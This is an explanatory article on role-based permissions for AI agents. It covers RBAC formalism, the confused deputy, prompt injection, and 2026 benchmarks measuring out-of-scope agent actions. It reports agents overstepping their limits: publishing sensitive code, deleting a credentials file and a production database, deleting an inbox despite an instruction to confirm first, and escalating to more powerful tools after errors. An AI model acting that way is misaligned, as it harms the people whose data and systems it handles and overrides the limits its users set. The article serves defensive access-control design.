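# Role-based permissions for AI agents: who may read, write, approve, send, publish, deploy, delete and call outside services

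## What access control is and what an AI agent adds to it

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data and services. It lets a pharmacist read a prescription but not rewrite the diagnosis, and it usually prevents the bank clerk who enters a payment from releasing it. Many organisations assign access by job. An administrator defines a role such as "billing clerk", gives it the rights the job needs, and assigns people to it. The role stays the same as people join and leave.

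The same systems now also take requests from AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and making tool calls, together with the software that runs it, called the harness. A tool call is one request to a program or service, with a named operation and its arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting tools to models. A growing share of those tools change something rather than just look something up.

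### One ticket, step by step

Suppose Ana, who works on the support desk of an online shop, tells the agent to deal with ticket 4471. The model receives her instruction and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and the arguments the tool needs. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the ticket itself. Instead, it writes a structured request for the operation `read_ticket` with the argument 4471. The harness extracts this request from the model's output, runs it against the help-desk system and returns the result to the model as text.

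The ticket comes from a customer who paid twice for one order. The model's second request calls `find_customer` with the email address from the ticket, and the harness returns the customer's name, postal address and order history. The third calls `write_reply`, which stores a draft with an apology and a refund date.

Ana named none of these steps. The agent could have searched by surname, pulled up forty strangers' records, and still ended with the same draft. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor choosing the action, the user who wanted the task done, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different entities. When Ana uses the help desk herself, she is both the actor and the user, and the help desk can identify her. When the agent acts for her, the help desk receives a valid credential and a customer's email address, neither of which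 shows whether Ana wanted that customer looked up.

### Permission, authority, grant, approval

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines the basic term "principal" as the entity in a computer system that receives authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. Ana is a principal, and the agent can be one too. *AuthorityLens* (2026) admits both humans and language models as principals, provided that each one's contributions are individually attributable.

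*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four terms that people often use interchangeably. A permission is a rule that allows one operation on one kind of resource, such as reading tickets. Authority is everything a principal can bring about with its permissions and credentials. It is usually broader than the list of permissions suggests, because permissions combine. For example, a principal that can read customer records and send mail can disclose those records. A task grant is the part of a user's authority that she gives an agent for one task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. Ana's grant might cover ticket 4471 and the customer who wrote it, and let the agent write drafts but not send them. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by someone entitled to give it, that one described action may run.

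None of this can be inferred from the model's list of tools, which only determines what the agent is able to do. For example, `find_customer` accepts any email address, but Ana's grant covers one customer. If the agent looks up a second customer, the call succeeds even though nobody authorised it, which makes it an out-of-scope action. Permission for one step also doesn't carry over to the next. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that may read certain records and could process them either locally or through a hosted service. Using the hosted service shares the records with another party, and the right to read them doesn't necessarily cover that.

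The same product can also have very different authority from one installation to another. In a banking example in *AuthorityLens*, a case handler in one system can pay directly through the payment service. In another, the case handler can only request a payment, and a separate reviewer can only approve one. What OpenAI's coding agent Codex may do depends on whether it is set to "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" or "Full Access", so *AuthorityLens* measures authority for each configuration and not for the product.

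### Role-based access control

Role-based access control, or RBAC, puts a layer of roles between people and permissions. The idea goes back to the multi-user systems of the 1970s, but for a long time vendors meant different things by it. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) laid out a family of models from simple to elaborate, and *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) turned that work into a draft standard. The American standards committee INCITS adopted the proposal in 2004 as INCITS 359, according to the *RBAC Library*, the history page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest edition, INCITS's *Information technology* (2012), still has the draft's two parts, a reference model and a specification of the functions a system must offer.

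The model starts from users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. A role is a job function with some authority and responsibility attached. Two relations do most of the work:

UA ⊆ U × R (which users hold which roles)

PA ⊆ P × R (which permissions belong to which roles)

Both are many-to-many. If Ana moves from support to purchasing, an administrator removes one pair from UA and adds another, instead of finding and removing her old rights one at a time. The extra layer is useful in practice because a role's permissions tend to change more slowly than its membership, as Sandhu and colleagues report from a NIST study of 28 organisations.

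A session belongs to exactly one user and switches on some subset of that user's roles:

roles(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }

The permissions available in session s are then the union, over every role r in roles(s), of { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }. Suppose Ana holds two roles: Support Clerk, which lets her read tickets, read customers and save drafts, and Refund Approver, which lets her approve refunds. A session with only Support Clerk switched on has three permissions. She can leave Refund Approver off until she needs to approve a refund.

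Roles can inherit permissions from one another. A hierarchy is a partial order on R, written r₁ ≥ r₂, in which the senior role r₁ has every permission of the junior role r₂. For instance, a physician has all the permissions of a health-care provider and some additional ones. Inheritance saves repetition, but it also gives senior roles permissions that nobody reviewed individually.

Separation of duties is the rule that no single principal may hold or use certain combinations of permissions, so that fraud or a major error takes more than one person. Ferraiolo and colleagues express it as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is a whole number of at least 2. In the static form, no user may hold n or more roles from rs:

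for every t ⊆ rs with |t| ≥ n, no user holds all the roles in t

With rs = {Billing Clerk, Accounts Receivable Clerk} and n = 2, nobody can hold both roles. An organisation that splits purchasing into four roles might set n = 3, so that one person can hold at most two of them. Where there is a role hierarchy, the rule must also count inherited roles. Otherwise, an Accounts Receivable Supervisor who inherits the Accounts Receivable Clerk role could also become a Billing Clerk and so hold both roles.

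The dynamic form applies the same pair to each session s, requiring |roles(s) ∩ rs| < n. A shop may let an employee hold both the Cashier and Cashier Supervisor roles but not use both at once. The supervisor signs off corrections to a cash drawer, and to become supervisor the employee has to drop the cashier role, which closes her own drawer. The definition has a small gap that matters more for agents than it did for cashiers. The text of the 2001 proposal describes roles activated "within or across" a user's sessions, but the formula tests each session separately. A user with two sessions open could be cashier in one and supervisor in the other and still satisfy the formula. Sandhu and colleagues had already described a constraint that closes the gap, a cap on how many sessions a user may have active. A system that lets an agent open sessions freely needs either that cap or a check across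 all of the agent's sessions.

The mathematics doesn't require the members of U to be people. Both papers define a user as a human being "for simplicity" and say that the concept could extend to intelligent autonomous agents. So an administrator can add the pair (support agent, Support Clerk) to UA, and every formula above still works. But the model doesn't control the order of operations. Sandhu and colleagues place that control outside RBAC, and give the example of a purchase requisition that must pass through several steps before it becomes an order. An agent that reads a customer record and then mails it somewhere may have used two permissions that are each acceptable on their own.

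### Least privilege, complete mediation and finer rules

Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial underlie access control. Least privilege means that a principal gets only the permissions its work needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every protected object, not only the first.

RBAC supports least privilege but does not enforce it. An administrator can give a role one permission or four hundred, and Sandhu and colleagues state that a security officer could configure the system so that it violates the principle. Agents make it harder both to limit permissions to what the work needs and to check every action. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent can reach one goal by several plans that need different permissions. The permissions the work needs are therefore not fixed before it starts. A single agent action may also set off effects in other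 tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the first call does not cover those effects. Checks can also go out of date. If someone withdraws approval for a queued message, the system should not send it just because it passed a check an hour earlier.

Roles are also coarse. "Support Clerk may read customer records" covers every customer, and narrowing it to the customer on ticket 4471 with roles alone would take a new role for every ticket. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) handles this with rules over the attributes of the subject, the object, the action and the environment. Such a rule might allow `find_customer` if the caller holds the role Support Clerk, the ticket is open and assigned to this session, and the email address matches the one on the ticket. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that the access question for an agent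 is usually about parameters such as the specific recipient, amount or class of record, and that a network rule which lets an agent reach the payments service doesn't restrict which payments it may make. That seems right, but roles still set an outer limit that people can review, and attributes narrow it for each call.

### The confused deputy

Correct permissions do not prevent every failure. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing data because it had permission to write to that file, even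 though the user did not.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

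An RBAC check would not have protected the billing file, since the compiler had permission to write there. The same problem arises for the support agent if ticket 4471 includes a request for another customer's address. The agent may read customer records and write replies, so every call passes the check. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where text that the agent was only supposed to read works as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content takes effect with the user's authority. They conclude that a check must account for both who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the request came from. The content's origin is much harder to establish for an agent than for Hardy's compiler, because the compiler receives a file name in a designated field, whereas the model receives Ana's instruction and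 the customer's letter as one stretch of text. Capabilities still help if the agent holds only the one for this customer's record, but they help less once it holds several and chooses among them based on what it has just read.

### What human roles take for granted

Roles designed for staff assume that the holder works at human speed, answers for what happens under one identity, and has some judgement. The formulas leave out these assumptions, and an agent weakens all three, some more than others.

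An agent can use its permissions much faster than a person can. A clerk's role typically gives access to far more records than the clerk will ever open, and organizations accept this because a person can only open so many in a day. At one record a minute, a clerk gets through 480 in eight hours. An agent making one call a second gets through the same number in eight minutes, long before anyone reads a log. An agent can also split a task into parallel parts and start subordinate agents for them, a capacity that *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes as without precedent in the management of human or service identities. Limits on the rate of calls and the number of sessions can restore much of the protection that human speed used to provide.

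An organisation chooses whether an agent runs under its own identity or a person's. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation of duties breaks down unless user identifiers correspond one-to-one to human beings, since a person with two identifiers can approve her own request. If an agent runs on Ana's credential, the logs attribute its actions to her. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes that no later reader can then tell her actions from the agent's. Giving the agent its own identity fixes the log but doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Separate identifiers also protect separation of duties less than they appear to, because the 2001 proposal relied on people with different skills or divergent interests holding the separate roles.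 If one instance of a model requests a payment and another instance approves it, they satisfy every constraint on user assignment (UA) but may well make the same mistake.

Access control also relies on the judgement of the person who holds a role. A person's role always allows somewhat more than the current task requires, so the organisation trusts her not to look up a neighbour, to leave a powerful role switched off until she needs it, and to find it odd when a customer's letter asks for someone else's address. Agents often behave sensibly in such cases too, but an administrator who gives an agent a clerk's role relies on it to do so every time, and a rate limit or separate account can't replace that judgement when it fails. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents step outside their task, which partly determines how much narrower than a clerk's role an agent's should be.

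## Why an agent's actions are hard to predict from its task

In ordinary software, a programmer decides which calls are possible before the program runs. If Ana's shop used a conventional refund script, a reviewer could see from the code that it reads the ticket, finds the customer by the email address on it and saves a draft. Even if the script branched, every branch would be in the code, so the reviewer could list every call it might make and grant exactly those permissions.

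An agent's calls can't be listed in advance, because the result of each one influences what the model requests next. If `find_customer` returns two accounts for the same email address, the model may read both order histories, ask Ana which account is right, or search old tickets. Ana's instruction mentions none of these steps, and the choice among them depends on data she had not seen when she gave the instruction.

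The text that the model works from also mixes sources with different levels of authority. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is permitted to send a summary to one partner contact. The permission doesn't name the contact, but a trusted directory identifies her as Alice. A document that the agent retrieves during the task contains a request to copy in Bob, which would widen the permission, and a document has no authority to do that. The model gets both names in the same stretch of text and has to work out who may receive the summary.

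### One goal, several plans

Because different plans need different permissions, Zhou and Zhang set a condition on the choice of plan. Let g be the goal, q a quality threshold, and Π_q(g) the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should choose a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

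Their assistant, which can use local or hosted processing, is an example. Its task is to prepare a report from approved records, pass the draft to another agent for review, and send the result to a named recipient. Suppose G contains four permissions: read the approved records, analyse them locally, share the draft with the reviewer, and send the reviewed report to that recipient. A plan that processes the records locally needs exactly these four, so it satisfies the condition. A plan that retrieves a broader dataset and uploads it to a hosted analysis service fails, even if its report is just as good, because G doesn't include permission to read the extra data or to disclose it to the service.

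A common way to apply least privilege is to take a plan and remove every permission it doesn't use. This removes nothing from the hosted plan, which needs the broader dataset and the upload, even though the plan is more intrusive than necessary. Zhou and Zhang conclude that comparing plans has to come before trimming permissions. If no adequate plan fits within the granted permissions, G, the agent can propose a specific extension, offer a lesser result or ask for clarification.

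More than one plan can meet the condition, which doesn't rank them. One plan may read sensitive records locally while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, and neither plan's permissions include all of the other's. Someone has to decide which exposure matters more to the organisation.

An ordinary role check enforces a weaker condition. Suppose the assistant's role includes the upload tool because other tasks need it, and call the role's permissions P. The check only enforces A(π) ⊆ P, which the hosted plan satisfies. The user's grant G is smaller than P, so whether the agent uses permissions outside G depends on the plan the model picks. Several research groups measured in 2026 how often agents do this.

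### Tasks with the forbidden path left open

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. Of these, 44 are based on documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instruction, and the other 242 are variations that change the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of unauthorised actions. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there from her account. In one run, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

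The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one listed out-of-scope action in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, among the 6,327 runs that completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within scope.

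Zhang and colleagues' estimate that an agent will go beyond what the user authorised in one of every five delegated tasks applies only to tasks like those in their benchmark, and most people's tasks are different. The researchers built every task around a situation meant to prompt the agent to overstep. Many of the tickets a support desk handles contain no such situation. The researchers also deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible, since blocking it would have hidden the behaviour they wanted to observe. The 19.2% figure could also be too low for the benchmark's own tasks, because the judges looked only for the actions on each task's list. It is therefore not a field rate, and the comparisons between conditions are more useful than the total.

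More reasoning produced no clear gain on average, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. An administrator can't assume that a model needs looser controls because it reasons for longer.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious prompt injection (17.6%). The benign pressures included an old instruction that no longer applied, an urgent item next to the one the agent was handling, and a proper procedure that took more steps than a shortcut. Developers may have trained these models more to resist planted commands than to resist inconvenience. A filter that looks for attacks would not help in the benign cases, because they contain no attack.

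The agents could also consult a simulated user, who replied only when contacted and refused any forbidden action they proposed. Runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing had an out-of-scope rate of 14.0%, against 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an association, since a more cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 out-of-scope runs in which the agent contacted the user, it asked its first question only after it had taken a forbidden action. An agent's tendency to ask is useful, but it doesn't replace a check that holds the call until somebody answers.

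To check whether agents behaved consistently, the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, for a total of 720 task-agent pairings. In 24.3% of the pairings, the agent overstepped at least once in three attempts. If every run had an independent chance of about 19% of an overstep, the figure would be around 47%. Oversteps therefore seem to cluster in particular pairings, so testing an agent on its real tasks can find many of them. However, a single run without an overstep is weak evidence that an agent will stay within bounds, because some agents did so on one attempt and not on another.

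### What the wording of a request changes

Users rarely list what an agent must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what coding agents do when the user hasn't said. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two of the files are rubbish, and one, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would still have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

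The OverEager-Gen benchmark includes 76 scenarios in two versions that are identical except for a block of text stating the scope of the user's consent. When Claude Code ran on the model GLM-4.6, it overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios with the block and 17.1% without it. Removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. A plain statement of limits is easy to write and, on these results, can work very well. But a test whose prompt spells out the boundary only measures whether the agent can follow stated limits, not how it will behave when a user just writes "clean this up".

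It is less certain how much the statement helps in general. Qu and colleagues hand-picked the 76 scenarios as a sensitive set. When they also randomly varied the phrasing, files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

Qu and colleagues then ran a larger set of 500 scenarios across four coding products, for about 7,500 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source harness. They attribute the gap to permission policy, because OpenHands stops to ask before it continues and the other three products are more permissive by default.

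A follow-up complicates that picture. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, set out to provoke oversteps as efficiently as possible. They combined 24 kinds of overstep with five ways of expressing consent, such as silence or an explicit refusal, which gives 120 cells. For each cell c, the sampler keeps a probability distribution over the unknown rate of oversteps:

θ_c ~ Beta(α_c, β_c), starting from α_c = β_c = 1

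A run with an overstep adds 1 to its cell's α_c, and a run without one adds 1 to β_c. Before each round, the sampler draws a random value from every cell's distribution, Beta(α_c, β_c), and favours the cells with the highest draws. A cell with six oversteps in eight runs has the distribution Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.7, so it will usually get a higher draw than a cell with one overstep in eight, whose distribution is Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.2. Quotas guarantee at least 15 runs for every kind of overstep and prevent any one kind from making up too many of the runs. The pipeline also adds small nudges to the prompt or the files.

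The agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, with 500 runs for each of 20 pairings of product and model. Rates for individual pairings ranged from 4.80% to 57.20%. Qu and colleagues rightly call this an elicitation rate, not a measure of prevalence, since the method deliberately looks for cases where agents overstep. Their scoring is also strict, counting an unrequested new file as an overstep even if the user would have been glad of it. The similarity to the 19.2% in AuthorizationBench is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either figure, because the two tests are constructed differently.

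OpenHands was the most restrained product in OverEager-Gen but had the highest rates in SNARE. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in OverEager-Gen and 42.80% in SNARE, while Claude Code's was 27.7% and 19.60%. The scoring rule, the adaptive sampling and some differences in configuration could each have contributed, but the published results don't separate their effects. A buyer comparing these two products would reach opposite conclusions about which is safer, depending on the study used.

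The studies also differ on whether the harness or the model matters more. In SNARE, the harness accounts for 56.1% of the explained variation between pairings and the model for 20.8%. In AuthorizationBench, the harness averages range from 18.1% to 19.7%, and the model averages from 15.4% to 23.7%. One likely reason is that all three harnesses in AuthorizationBench had the same business tools, while the coding products in SNARE ran more or less as their makers ship them. An organisation that wants a rate for its own agent has to measure that agent with the tools and settings it uses.

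### Reaching for the stronger tool

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still use more privilege than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any one of which can complete the task alone. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might use a narrow calendar reader or a workspace tool that also opens email and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the lower-privilege tools were sufficient, because otherwise choosing a higher-privilege one might have been the correct decision.

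A choice of tool counts as over-privileged if the agent has not yet tried a lower-privilege tool that is sufficient for the task. The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail occasionally with temporary faults unrelated to privilege, such as connection errors. The agent had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or escalate.

Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged choices, 48 came after faults had caused weaker tools to fail. It made 13 of these after trying one weaker tool and 35 after trying two. It chose a high-privilege tool straight away in only 5 scenarios.

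The agents were free to use all six tools, and trying something different after two errors is often sensible. These actions used authority needlessly but weren't necessarily out of scope. They still make the role harder to design. An administrator who watches the agent while the network is working may see that it doesn't use the powerful tools and conclude that leaving them in the role is harmless. The agent may then start using them when the network fails.

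Labelling the tools helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models, adding a privilege class and cost to each tool's description. This reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried the standard tools. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, agents completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. In the rest, they either used a high-privilege tool or didn't finish.

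### A rule that lived only in the prompt

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, *Fortune*). She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Yue had tried the agent on a small toy inbox before moving it to her real one, which she called a "rookie mistake".

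Summer Yue's instruction to her agent was clear enough. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well on a test inbox for weeks. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed every process on the host machine. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempt to delete them. All of these accounts rely on what Yue posted.

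The probable cause is context compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue suspected the size of the inbox set it off. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the harness compresses the earlier material. If the compressed version leaves out an instruction to wait for confirmation, the model continues without that instruction. Yue did not claim that this was the full explanation. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed one. Zhang and colleagues include this kind of pressure in AuthorizationBench, where a volume of ordinary material blurs or pushes out an early detail about the limits.

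Other deletions have done far more damage, such as a coding agent's erasure of PocketOS's production database, which Qu and colleagues cite. Yue's case is useful because so little else went wrong. There was no attacker, the rule was explicit, and the user knew the subject better than almost anyone. But the agent could always delete mail, in both the toy inbox and the real one, and one sentence in the prompt was supposed to keep it from doing so. If its credential had allowed reading and labelling but not deletion, the delete calls would have failed even after compaction dropped that sentence.

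### Judging a role by what it enables

A properly enforced permission limits which plans can succeed, while an instruction only changes which plan the model is likely to choose. The effect of the consent block shows that instructions are still worth writing well, but even a low rate of oversteps adds up over many tasks. If a support agent handles 400 tickets a day and a careful prompt keeps it in scope on 99% of them, it still oversteps on four tickets a day, and its role determines how bad each overstep can be.

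A role can allow much more than a task's expected path uses, so the natural way to review it, checking its permissions against that path, can miss excessive access. For ticket 4471, the expected path has three calls, all about one customer, and looks harmless. But if the shop has 40,000 customers and the role puts no condition on the arguments, the role allows the agent to copy any customer's record into any draft. Adding a mail tool with a free choice of recipient lengthens the expected path by one call, but allows the agent to send any of those records to any address. Zhou and Zhang similarly think evaluation should examine the unauthorised effects that remain enabled as well as the agent's observed behaviour. A normal run can leave excessive access unused, so reviewers can't rely on logs of good runs to find it.

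By that standard nearly every useful role looks alarming, including the one Ana holds. An agent also needs enough access to look around before it can find a modest plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving authority in stages. The agent first gets limited access for exploration, then looks for an adequate plan within that grant and requests any further access separately. On the support desk, it could begin with the ticket alone and receive access to one customer's record once the ticket shows whose it is. This adds a step, and it works best where looking around takes less access than doing the job.

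To the model, a refused call is another obstacle, and Yang and colleagues found that agents often respond to obstacles by trying a more powerful tool. Their tests used connection errors rather than refusals, so this is not direct evidence, but it would be unwise to assume that an agent stops at the first "access denied". If an administrator takes away `delete_customer` but leaves a general database tool with write access, the agent can still delete the customer. To forbid an effect, the administrator has to find every operation in the role that can produce it, and tool names don't reliably identify those operations.

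## Sorting the agent's actions into eight classes

Before an administrator can forbid an effect, she needs a list of every operation the agent can reach. She can start with the agent's tool list, but the agent may also be able to run other programs on its machine or use its credentials for operations that none of its tools cover. Some calls also trigger automations. If Ana's help desk emails a satisfaction survey whenever someone marks a ticket as resolved, then using `set_status` to resolve a ticket also sends mail to the customer, although there is nothing about mail in the tool's definition.

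Each operation then goes into one or more of eight classes, according to its effects and not its name.

### What each class covers

A *read*, such as `read_ticket`, returns data without changing the source. Its main harm is exposure, which begins once the record is in the model's context, because any later call could send it elsewhere. Reading also brings in text that other people wrote, including any instructions they planted.

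A *write*, such as `update_address`, creates or changes a record in the organisation's own systems. Bad writes are easy to miss because the record still looks normal and staff keep relying on it. If the agent enters the wrong postcode, staff may not notice until a parcel fails to arrive.

*Approve* covers operations that record a confirmation another action depends on, such as `approve_refund`. The call changes very little data, but it uses up a check meant to catch someone else's mistake.

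A *send* delivers content to recipients the caller specifies. After `send_reply` runs, the customer has a copy of the message and can hold the shop to what it says, including a wrong refund date that was only a typo in the draft.

*Publish* makes content available to an open audience, for instance by uploading a software package to a public registry. The organisation can't find out who has copied the content, so it can't send them a correction. A newsletter to 9,000 subscribers is still a send, because the shop has their addresses.

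*Deploy* puts code or configuration into service on a running system. An operation such as `release_version` can spread one fault widely. For example, a mistake in a pricing rule affects every order until someone rolls back the release.

*Delete* removes data or a resource, as `delete_file` does. How bad the loss is depends on backups, which the agent often can't see.

An *external call* sends a request to a service that another organisation runs, such as a translation service. The service receives everything in the request's arguments, and the organisation using the agent can't inspect what the service does with them.

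Payments don't have their own class. A refund through a payment provider counts as both a write to the shop's accounts and an external call. An organisation whose agents move a lot of money may well want a ninth class for payments.

### Four questions about each operation

*Can someone undo it, and for how long?* Ana can restore a customer's old address until the next parcel leaves, so if the warehouse ships at six, she has an hour to undo a change made at five. A deleted-items folder that empties after thirty days only helps if somebody notices the loss before then. Some effects can't really be reversed. Zhou and Zhang point out that a refund may help recover from a mistaken purchase but can't reverse an unauthorised disclosure.

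*Who outside sees it?* Changing a public status page from "working" to "outage" reveals hardly any data, but every customer may act on it.

*Does data cross a boundary?* Data can leave an organisation without any person looking at it, as when an agent uploads records to a hosted analysis service. It can also cross boundaries inside the organisation, such as the one between payroll and the support desk. If an outside company hosts the model, everything the agent reads goes to that company. Asking about this at each call would be pointless, so the organisation has to decide beforehand which data the agent may read.

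*Does it change what anyone may do later?* Adding a role, creating an access token and editing the agent's own settings file all do. These changes look small and are easy to reverse, but removing a role doesn't undo what someone did while holding it. For an agent, this may be the most important of the four questions, because one such change can let it bypass all the other limits.

### Names that hide an effect

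`create_event` is a write when Ana blocks out an hour for herself. It can also be a send if she adds a customer as a guest, because many calendar systems email guests an invitation containing the title and description. An agent with no mail tool could use these invitations to email customers.

The class can also depend on settings outside the tool. For example, `merge_branch` deploys rather than only writes if the code repository is set to release every change made to its main branch. A list of classes copied from another organisation may therefore be wrong.

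Fetching a web page is both a read and an external call, because the address the agent chooses can carry information to whoever runs the site. If the address ends in a customer's name and postcode, the site's owner can find both in the server log, even if the page doesn't exist.

Saving a file under an existing name deletes the old contents unless the system keeps earlier versions. Changing a document's sharing setting from "only me" to "anyone with the link" publishes it, even though the document doesn't move. Making the same change to a folder may also publish anything staff add to it later.

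An operation with several effects needs the permission for each of them. Let E(o) be the set of effects of operation o, each a class of action on one kind of resource, and P the role's permissions. The call may run only if

E(o) ⊆ P

The strictest default among the effects applies to the whole operation. With the defaults in the order allow < approve < deny, this is

d(o) = max { d(e) : e ∈ E(o) }

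If the agent may write to Ana's calendar freely but needs approval to send anything to a customer, it needs approval to create an event with a customer as a guest. If the administrator can set only one default for `create_event`, Ana's solo bookings will need approval too. The administrator can avoid this by splitting the tool into two versions, one without a guest field.

### Shells and database consoles

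Some tools are too general to classify. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's current specification, includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a database query to run. Depending on the query and the account's rights, this tool can read one order or delete a table. A shell, which runs any command the agent writes, could have all eight kinds of effect. In a March post on tool safety, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a single injected instruction could cause an agent with unrestrained shell access to leak data.

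An administrator can split such a tool or confine it. To split a database console, she replaces it with narrow operations such as `get_order`, which runs one fixed query and accepts only an order number. To confine the console, she connects it through an account that can, for example, read three tables and change nothing. A confined shell might run in a container with a copy of the code, no network and no credentials. Splitting gives her operations she can classify, but when nobody can predict the commands, as in most programming, confinement is more suitable.

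Scanning the agent's commands for dangerous words is a poor substitute for either. A filter that blocks the database command `DELETE` will let through an `UPDATE` that blanks every field.

### Sixteen operations

The table applies these questions to Ana's support desk and to a coding agent the shop's developers use. "Allow" means the call runs without confirmation, "approve" means it waits for a person to confirm it, and "deny" means the agent has no permission to make it.

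| Operation | Class | Can someone undo it? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_customer`, with the email address on the ticket | read | Nothing to undo | allow |
| `export_customers`, all records to a file | read, write | The file yes, the exposure no | deny |
| `write_reply`, as a draft | write | Yes, until someone sends it | allow |
| `update_address` | write | Until the next parcel leaves | approve |
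| `approve_refund` | approve | Until the payment goes out | deny |
| `send_reply` | send | No | approve |
| `create_event`, with a customer as guest | write, send | The event yes, the invitation no | approve |
| `set_sharing`, to anyone with the link | write, publish | The setting yes, copies no | deny |
| `publish_package` | publish | Withdrawal may be possible, but copies remain | approve |
| `merge_branch`, with automatic release | write, deploy | The release yes, its effects in the meantime often not | approve |
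| `save_file`, over a file with no earlier versions | write, delete | No | approve |
| `delete_file`, for a temporary file the agent made | delete | No, but the agent can make it again | allow |
| `delete_customer` | delete | While a backup exists | deny |
| `fetch_page`, at any address | read, external call | No | approve |
| `add_role` | write | The role yes, its use no | deny |
| `run_shell`, unconfined | potentially all eight | Depends on the command | deny |

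The agent may not perform operations that change what anyone may do later, or that reach far beyond a single task. It needs approval for any other operation that is hard to undo or replace, is visible to outsiders, or moves data across a boundary. These are judgements for one shop, and another might reasonably let its agent send routine delivery updates without approval.

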